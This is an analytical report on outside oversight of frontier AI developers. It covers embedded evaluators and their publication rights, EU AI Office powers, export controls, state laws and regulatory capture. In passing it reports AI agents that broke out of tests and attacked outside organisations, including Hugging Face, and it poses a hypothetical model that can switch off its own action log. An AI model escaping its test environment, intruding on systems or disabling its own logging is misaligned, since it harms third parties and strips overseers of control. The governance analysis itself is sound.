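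Anthropic's agreement with METR is much closer to the access Altman promised. METR's six staff members have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what assessors published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, so METR's bargaining probably influenced the terms.

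But only METR has that access. In September, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture and promised embedded specialists access "comparable to an employee's", according to IT Pro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In October, it said its partnerships with everyone except METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more of both after the current review. Both companies have therefore promised more than most of their assessors have received.

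Companies have good reason to be cautious with outside assessors. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and one careless remark could give away a rival's training method. Assessors can also be easier to steal from than the companies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit these risks at Anthropic, METR walls off its embedded team even from colleagues who work with the company on other projects, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains.

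A different worry is that AI companies choose their own assessors and may have financial ties to them. Anthropic says assessors should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially, but it picks them itself, as OpenAI does. Anthropic also expects to invest at least $1 billion with Accenture over five years to expand this kind of work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but a firm that has discussed being bought by OpenAI may be less suited to criticising it.

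Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't remove the examiners, because they work for an authority with legal power over it, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

### A serious fault that the assessor may not publish

Suppose an assessor discovers that a model engineers use every day can switch off the log of its own actions. Fixing this would require withdrawing the model for a month, which would cost the company $10 million. If outsiders learned that the company knew about the fault and kept using the model anyway, it would lose $40 million in contracts. Considering only money, the company should fix the fault if it thinks there is more than a 25% (10/40) chance that outsiders will find out.

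| What the assessor may do | Chance that outsiders find out if the company does nothing | Expected loss | Does the company fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only the company | 10% | $4 million | No |
| Also announce that the company removed a serious finding | 30% | $12 million | Yes |
| Publish the finding | 100% | $40 million | Yes |

As the middle row shows, an assessor with the right to object to redactions can let journalists and officials know that there is something to ask about without revealing anything about the fault. METR has this right at Anthropic, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish at all. Transluce couldn't tell the public about this fault if OpenAI used the model only internally.

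In this example, publication would make no difference if the fix cost $2 million, because the company would make it even if the assessor could tell nobody else. This may be why OpenAI patched the flaws that METR and Redwood found in the summer, although the public got only a broad summary of their 61-page report. The flaws also threatened OpenAI itself, and its agents had just shown what they could do when nobody stopped them.

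In that summer review, METR and Redwood weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future reviews. Restricting disclosure this way makes even honest reports less credible. Suppose ten companies publish reassuring summaries and two of them omit a serious finding. If assessors can't mention redactions, readers must treat every summary as 20% likely to omit one. Letting assessors mention them would show readers which two to distrust and give the other eight companies the credit they deserve.

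If an assessor published a fault immediately, an attacker could use it before the company fixed it. A sensible agreement would therefore give the company a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, after which the assessor could publish whether or not the fix was ready. Without a deadline, the company could keep delaying publication by saying it needed more time. If the agreement allowed it, the assessor could also report the fault in confidence to an authority that can order a fix.

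Even an assessor allowed to publish could hold back criticism in the hope that the company will invite it again. METR's experience with Anthropic is encouraging. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR wider access than it gave any of its other assessors. METR can also risk annoying a developer because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. A small firm that earned most of its income from one AI company would have more to lose.

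## Legal powers and compliance in advance of enforcement

METR needs Anthropic's permission to examine Anthropic's models, but the EU AI Office can use legal powers that don't depend on a company's consent. Since 2 August 2026, when those powers took effect, it has been able to demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The companies had known for two years that the powers were coming, so the law may have started to influence them before the Office first used its powers.

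### What the EU AI Office can order

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission five main powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office does the work on its behalf. The Act defines a systemic risk roughly as a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| Power | Article | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and other information about a model | The request must give its purpose, legal basis and deadline |
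| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information was insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Required measures | 93 | Make the provider meet its obligations or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Market restriction | 93 | Make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
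| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission doesn't have to work through the list in order, so it can fine a company for ignoring a request without testing its model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures. The €15 million is therefore the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

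Losing the European market could cost a large developer more than the fine. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU. The largest possible fine would be €600 million. European sales bring in about €333 million a month, so a restriction on all the company's models would cost it more than €600 million in revenue within two months, though it would also save the expense of serving those customers.

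The AI Office can order a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation gives it serious grounds for concern, and evaluations need skilled staff. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU then added 38 people, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

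In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough. This is sensible for a small office, but it makes the office's influence harder to measure because outsiders rarely hear what companies agree to in private meetings.

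### The first requests

The office first used its powers in August 2026, when it sent information requests to AI companies. It probably sent them on 24 August, the date given by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them.

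The companies almost certainly had to answer the August requests, though there is confusion about this, partly because of the requests' title. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office called each one a "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot made by the company that built the underlying model, a provider may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only for a false or misleading answer. But the August requests concerned the models themselves, which Article 91 covers. That article has no such option and obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had also announced beforehand that such requests would become mandatory in August.

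The office sent two sets of requests. In the first, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their models' training content and had not joined its informal discussions. Virkkunen said the office had not sent requests to every provider because it had already talked closely with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company can therefore avoid a formal request by cooperating early, which gives the office some influence over firms it never formally questions.

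OpenAI and Anthropic both cooperated early over the summer's agent incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. Commission officials told Reuters that the companies had informed them before going public. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

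The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that each company had received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. The first request was probably the August questions on security, and the second the questions on the incidents, since Bloomberg reported that the Commission contacted both firms in October about the incidents.

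On 4 December, Bloomberg's sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening formal proceedings would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

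The case may depend on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Lawmakers wanted to protect innovation, and laboratories would get little done if they had to satisfy a regulator before every experiment.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

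The comparison makes good sense as policy but is less convincing as a reading of the law. Putting an AI system into service means supplying it for use, and OpenAI didn't supply its agents to Hugging Face. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory meant to collect data about how a system performs. The drafters don't seem to have considered how to classify a laboratory test in which an agent breaks out of its simulated environment.

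The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins when its main training run starts, and providers must assess its risks throughout that lifecycle. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, which a court could reject. But Article 55 itself mentions development, which would be odd if it covered only finished products.

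Article 2(8) also exempts testing only before a model goes on the market. An OpenAI model that European customers could already buy when the agents attacked Hugging Face would be much harder to exempt than an unreleased one. Two models powered those agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, so the exemption might apply to one but not the other. Apollo Research has argued that a company's own use of a model can also bring the model under the Act, for instance when staff in Europe use its output. On that view, an unreleased model that engineers already rely on for ordinary work would lose its exemption.

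Both sets of incidents also took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine took effect. The duties themselves had applied for a year by then. Penalties normally can't apply to conduct from before they existed, so the Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that nobody had corrected. Bloomberg's sources similarly described the possible violation as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

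Some of the Act's supporters share Scannell's reading and regret it. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped to write the Act, complained in September that it didn't cover research and testing, leaving Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier disagreed, saying the Act could apply from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the European market, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), an AFP article. A company can reasonably hope to win in court if even lawmakers who want a strong Act believe it has this gap.

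The company may still prefer not to contest the Commission's power in court. A lawsuit lasting several years would keep the incident in the news and could require the company to produce internal documents. Isolating its tests better, by contrast, would protect it from its own agents as well as from the Commission. The disputed power could therefore influence how companies test models even if judges eventually reject it.

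### Export controls and the suspension of two Claude models

In June 2026, before the EU could impose fines, American export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about 18 days.

Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive goods and technology. In the United States they can apply even if nothing crosses a border, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. This rule is awkward for AI companies, which have foreign customers and engineers and usually can't check the citizenship of every user. The only sure way to keep a model from foreign nationals may be to turn it off for everyone.

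To restrict a model because of its risks, the EU's AI Office has to investigate it and justify its concern. The US government can restrict a model's export if it judges that foreign access would threaten national security or foreign policy, without showing that the developer broke a safety rule. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts most such decisions from the usual procedures for making rules and challenging them in court. The government can therefore act quickly, but a company has less protection if the decision is mistaken or motivated by a grudge.

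The suspension is unusually clear evidence that the controls changed what Anthropic did. A company has little reason to withdraw a model from every customer unless something forces it to, so Anthropic would very probably have kept selling both models without the controls. The suspension is much weaker evidence that the controls made the models safer, because keeping a model from foreigners doesn't prevent an American from misusing it or the model from escaping during a test in San Francisco.

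American controls can also weaken European ones. Washington had tightly restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos outside the United States, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could test the model only after months of negotiations. A European official told AFP that this could happen again. The AI Office can demand access to a model that a company sells in Europe, but it has much less leverage over a company whose own government already forbids the sale.

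### Duties in California, New York and China

American states have relied mainly on requiring developers to publish safety information. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

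| | EU Act and Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can the authority order a model off the market? | Yes, after an investigation | No | No |

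A million-dollar penalty is small for a company that earns billions, and neither state requires developers to get approval before a release. The laws work mostly by letting attorneys general, journalists and employees with grievances compare what a company did with the framework it published.

A law that requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks also gives their lawyers a reason to weaken those frameworks. Suppose a safety team wants to write that the company will stop training if a model can copy itself to another computer. Breaking that promise would have been embarrassing before the law, and now it could also be illegal, so a lawyer might suggest writing that the company "will consider appropriate measures, which may include a pause". The promise would then be easier to enforce than it was before the law, but it would no longer commit the company to stopping.

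In February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The timing fits the worry that companies will loosen their policies to limit what the state can enforce. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and it had published a separate framework for the California law in December, so it didn't need to loosen its older policy for that purpose.

China's main check comes before the public launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess its security and register it with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must pass review by people, software or both. The service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions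 it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set that it should.

A Chinese company needs permission to launch a model, whereas a company in Europe or California may launch if it meets the legal requirements. This gives the Chinese regulator the same advantage as the school board in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because the company's default, not launching, is so unattractive. It should also lead companies to change their models before any official complains, since they can't earn money from the public until the models are approved.

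But passing shows only that a model does well on what the test covers. The Chinese standard concentrates on political content, discrimination, infringement of rights and similar problems, so a model that is very good at cyberattacks could pass. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules would therefore have been little help against an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened before any launch.

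### What companies changed before enforcement

Anticipatory compliance means changing conduct because one expects enforcement. The best place to look for it is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Industry helped draft the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025, more than a year before it could fine anyone. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security.

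A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework and to assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model before selling it, and report serious incidents.

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic signed at least part of the Code, while Meta declined. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. However, Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that, under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic even though both had signed.

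METR wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer and marked whether each passage came from the EU rules, California's law or neither. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. By November, METR had also taken California's law into account and added a section on reporting the risks of internal use. A lawyer could draft a compliant policy from the framework without knowing much about the company.

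The table compares four of the Code's requirements with what companies had written or done before July 2025 and afterwards.

| Requirement in the Code | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess harmful manipulation | Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 had no threshold for it | Its framework of September 2025 had one | Text |
| Reassess the most capable models at least every six months | Anthropic had adopted a six-month interval for its tests in October 2024 | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | Mostly the form, since the interval is older than the Code |
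| Go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable | OpenAI required sufficient safeguards before releasing a model rated High | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* forbids deployment until the risk is acceptable | Text, though OpenAI's staff decide what is acceptable |
| Give independent evaluators access to models | OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of o3 | OpenAI began embedded assessments in November 2026 | Conduct, but with other likely causes |

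Google DeepMind's new threshold is the best sign in the table that the Code influenced a framework. The company signed the Code in the summer and in September published a threshold for manipulation, one of the Code's four risks. But Google attributed the addition to its own research on manipulation, which it had been doing for some time, so it may have planned the threshold anyway.

OpenAI moved the other way in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks that its *Preparedness Framework* tracks. A public draft of the Code from March already included harmful manipulation, so the timing suggests that OpenAI was not yet adapting to the Code. However, it may have expected to address the requirement in a separate document, as it later did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

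Comparing framework texts is less informative when a company writes one framework for regulators and keeps another for its own decisions. If the first becomes stricter while the second becomes looser, a researcher who reads only the first will report progress. Researchers need to know which document staff use when a model fails a test a week before launch.

Anthropic's text watermark is better evidence because it changed a product. The AI Act's transparency rules require providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. The watermark does this by slightly influencing which words Claude chooses. The law firm Slaughter and May treats it as a change that Anthropic made worldwide to comply with EU rules. The firm explains that a company might not limit such a change to Europe because running a different version of a model for each region can take too much computing power.

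The watermark had little commercial appeal. Users were angry that it could affect Claude's answers, and some worried that text they had written and asked Claude to proofread would look machine-made. A company would be unlikely to invite those complaints without a legal reason. But several developers were already marking AI-generated images and video before the Act, so the law explains less of that practice.

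Whether the watermark was anticipatory depends on the model. The rules applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, but providers of older ones had until 2 December, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). A watermark in September was therefore ahead of the deadline for older versions of Claude but already required for a new version.

The July incident briefings are weaker evidence that companies comply before enforcement begins. OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission shortly before its powers took effect, possibly to start on good terms with a future enforcer. But both were about to tell the public, and a company about to disclose a break-in has good reason to tell the authorities first. The expectation of enforcement may have changed little beyond the order in which people were told.

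The second set of August requests is evidence that many companies didn't comply early. The duty to publish a summary of training content had applied since August 2025, and a year later more than 30 companies still hadn't published one in enough detail. Some may have had an excuse, because the Act gives providers until August 2027 for models on the market before the duty began. Others may have waited to see whether anyone would check. By October the Commission said several providers had complied with its requests, though it didn't name them.

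Most of these companies are not well known. Large developers with European customers, legal departments and a reputation to protect have more reason to act before a regulator contacts them. Even among them, the clearest change in conduct concerned a label on Claude's text. None of these examples shows a developer delaying a dangerous model because it expected a fine from the European Commission. Such a delay might not be public, but the company would have had good reason to mention it to the Commission when the first request arrived.

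## How companies influence the rules made for them

Companies can also influence a law before it passes. In 2021 Google asked the EU to keep open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems, as Yew and Judge (2025) recount in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. The exemption alone isn't enough to establish regulatory capture, because it doesn't show that Google's request made the difference or that the public is worse off.

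### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture means steering public rules towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. Some scholars use the term more broadly. A definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a company has captured officials even if it only persuaded them to correct a mistake in a formula. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about.

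Suppose a regulator drafts a rule that gives AI companies 24 hours to report a serious incident, and a company wants 72. Asking for 72 is lobbying. If the company uses its logs to show that engineers need two days to work out what happened, it is supplying expertise, and the longer deadline may produce better reports. If officials had already settled on 72 hours, the company simply agrees with the rule. It is capture if the official drafting the rule gives way because he hopes for a job at the company, when faster reports would have protected the public better.

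The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that agreement between a rule and one group's wishes doesn't by itself establish capture, a point that Tran and colleagues apply to AI. University researchers and small software firms also rely on open-source models, so European lawmakers may have had them in mind rather than Google. A convincing case for capture would need more evidence:

- a draft or internal note from before the company approached officials, showing what they had planned;
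- dated meetings, submissions or job offers that could have changed their minds;
- reasons to doubt other explanations, such as pressure from another group or new technical findings;
- a standard for the public interest, chosen before anyone looked at who won, by which the new rule is worse.

The standard is the hardest of these to agree on. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals, including innovation, privacy and fairness, and a rule that serves one may harm another.

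In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of capture, established firms want strict rules, such as licences, because these keep competitors out. Most of the experts worried instead that AI companies would get weak rules or none. One saw no need for regulatory barriers in an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, though they have used existing rules to their advantage. The paper also warns that groups threatened by AI, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, could try to capture a regulator, just as developers could.

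### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They didn't approach anyone at a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
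|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem, promote their own standards | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or promote researchers who agree with them | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
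| Media capture | Sponsor content and events, befriend journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Pay for campaigns, give favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall committees or enforcement | 1 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten officials with lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |
| Revolving door, public relations, personal relationships, shared group identity, influence on private auditors and standards bodies | Various | 3 to 6 each |

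Some of the agenda-setting that interviewees described looks helpful. Companies publish policies that lawmakers can copy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and run workshops for policymakers on the main harms of AI. But running the workshops also lets companies decide which harms to leave out. One researcher complained that the focus on text and image generation drew attention away from police and military uses. Companies also like to argue about technical details, which a former congressional staffer compared to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

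Several interviewees mentioned people who moved between government and industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. His contacts presumably got him meetings, but we can't infer from this how much of the final law he changed.

The table counts the interviews in which a channel came up as important. It doesn't measure each channel's influence. This is the reputational method that Dür warned about, and the list of channels may have prompted people to mention some they wouldn't have thought of. The interviews also took place before the United States or the EU had enforced any rules for general-purpose AI, so the revolving door may matter more now that companies need people who understand those rules. Most interviewees worried about the industry's influence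 but didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

### What companies tell officials

Officials who know little about AI turn to the most knowledgeable companies for help. If companies use this advantage to overwhelm regulators with technical material, their written comments on proposed rules should show it. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 U.S. federal dockets, where agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. They excluded mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, then used a language model to extract the sources each remaining comment cited.

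A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Trade association comments of the same length cited 1.7 times as many, those from government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, so companies weren't overwhelming officials with academic papers, at least in these comments. Trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual businesses, so a company can write informally about its own experience and leave the legal argument to its association.

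The study also found that 38 commenters made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. They included businesses, universities and campaign groups, so regulators should probably check the sources any frequent commenter cites, whoever funded them.

Citations are an imperfect measure of information, because a developer can describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything, and officials may have no other way to learn about it. Tran and colleagues also had no data on outcomes, partly because many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation, so they could measure who supplied documented evidence to agencies but not whose comments the agencies followed.

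Companies can also speak to lawmakers directly. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She coded the witnesses' statements for shared assumptions and found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values and must stay ahead of other countries.

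Senators sometimes repeated these ideas without the witnesses' caveats. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". An official who believes in such benefits and thinks nobody can stop the technology has little reason to consider strict limits. Leach draws here on Lukes's idea that power can work by shaping what people think their interests are.

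The hearings don't always suggest that senators learned these assumptions from companies. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, two hearings before an NVIDIA executive used the same image. The most striking estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a professor who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. To show that companies changed senators' minds, a researcher would need to know what the senators believed beforehand. Leach also doesn't trace the assumptions into the text of a bill. The industry's share of the witnesses is unclear too, because she counts 21 participants in one place and 16 in another.

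Yew and Judge describe how a company can use its safety work as an argument against binding rules:

1. The company promises that if its tests reveal a dangerous capability, it will add safeguards.
2. It presents the tests as rigorous, so that the promise looks reliable.
3. It tells lawmakers that the science of testing is too young for detailed legislation.
4. Governments and universities then work on better tests, while the company's promise remains voluntary.

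In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California safety bill, Amodei wrote that the newness of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge compare the strategy to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire can't cross it.

The two claims about testing are compatible, however, because a test can be good enough to reveal some dangers and still too crude to put into a law that will last ten years. Yew and Judge make a conceptual argument, with examples of what companies asked for. They don't claim that the safety techniques fail to protect people, or that companies use them only to avoid regulation. Showing an effect on a law would require evidence such as a draft from which legislators removed a compulsory test because they trusted a company's voluntary one.

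Voluntary policies can also make regulation easier. Several developers had written safety frameworks before California made them compulsory, so legislators could require something that companies had shown to be possible. The drawback was that companies had already decided what a framework looks like.

### The drafting of the EU Code of Practice

Developers officially took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025.

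All participants could comment on the drafts, but providers of general-purpose models were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. The Commission had justified the workshops when it planned the process, saying that the Code was mainly addressed to the providers and that the other participants would be able to read the minutes.

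It makes sense to consult the people who will have to carry out a rule, but reading the minutes is a poor substitute for attending the meeting. If a developer tells the chairs that a test is impractical, a rival expert who reads this a week later can't ask why before the discussion moves on.

One of the most disputed changes concerned large-scale illegal discrimination. The December draft required developers of the most advanced models to assess this risk, and the March draft moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the Code was making important protections voluntary. Developers had an interest in a shorter compulsory list, but there was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can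 discriminate too.

Industry didn't get everything it wanted. Harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list, and Meta refused to sign the final Code. A researcher could test whether the workshops caused the change on discrimination by comparing the minutes with the chairs' working drafts. If the chairs had moved the item before any developer objected to it, the complaint about access would still be reasonable, but this change wouldn't be evidence for it.

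### Lobbying and election spending

Companies pay for most of the lobbying on AI. The number of AI lobbyists in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry.

The table adds later figures. The lobbying amounts come from the companies' federal disclosures. The election amounts come from announcements by the groups or their donors, except for Meta's, which comes from press reports.

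| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying | $1.76 million in 2024, about $3 million in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying | $720,000 in 2024, about $3.1 million in 2025 |
| Meta | Federal lobbying on all subjects | About $26 million in 2025 |
| Leading the Future | Elections | $125 million raised in 2025 |
| Anthropic, through Public First Action | Elections | $20 million given in February 2026 |
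| Meta, through its own groups | State elections | $65 million planned by February 2026 |

The election money went to opposing sides. Leading the Future wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. Public First Action supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards and opposes attempts to override state laws without a strong national replacement. Early in the 2026 campaign, Leading the Future had raised about six times as much as Anthropic had given to Public First Action.

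Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such a campaign can also influence politicians it never attacks, and spending records don't show when a legislator drops a bill in response. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz promised to fund opponents of "misguided regulatory policy". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any rules for general-purpose AI.

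The Swiss study of energy policy found that large sums don't necessarily buy results. Donors may also spend most on candidates who were going to win anyway, to get access to them afterwards.

### When companies ask for regulation

Frontier companies often say they want regulation. Sceptics reply that these companies must earn a return on enormous investments, so they will support only rules that cost them little or hurt their competitors more. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would force rivals to match them. Another thought that companies back rules when a competitor is behaving unpopularly. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's control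 over regulation and the public narrative as a threat to the rule of law.

Defenders of the companies answer that executives can be sincerely worried about their own technology. A law would bind careless rivals too, so a sincere company has reason to ask for one. Companies also know which requirements would work. One of the experts pointed out that badly designed regulation is bad for business, which gives even a selfish company a reason to help officials design it well. And if the law makes a careless rival run a useful test, the public benefits whatever motive the company had for proposing it.

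Accusations of regulatory capture can also be self-serving. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* describes an industry tactic of opposing regulation by calling it regulatory capture. A company that wants no rules can claim that any rule favors its larger competitors. The same questions apply as for capture itself: what the rule would require, who would pay for it, and whether the public would be safer.

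Comparing what a law would cost a company and its rivals helps to show whether the company supports it out of sincerity or self-interest. Suppose a law would make every developer spend $50 million a year on safety tests. A company that already spends $50 million pays nothing extra, while a rival that spends $10 million has to find another $40 million, so the company's support is weak evidence of sincerity. If the company spent only $10 million and its rivals already spent $50 million, self-interest would be a much less likely explanation for its support, unless it expected something worse if the law failed.

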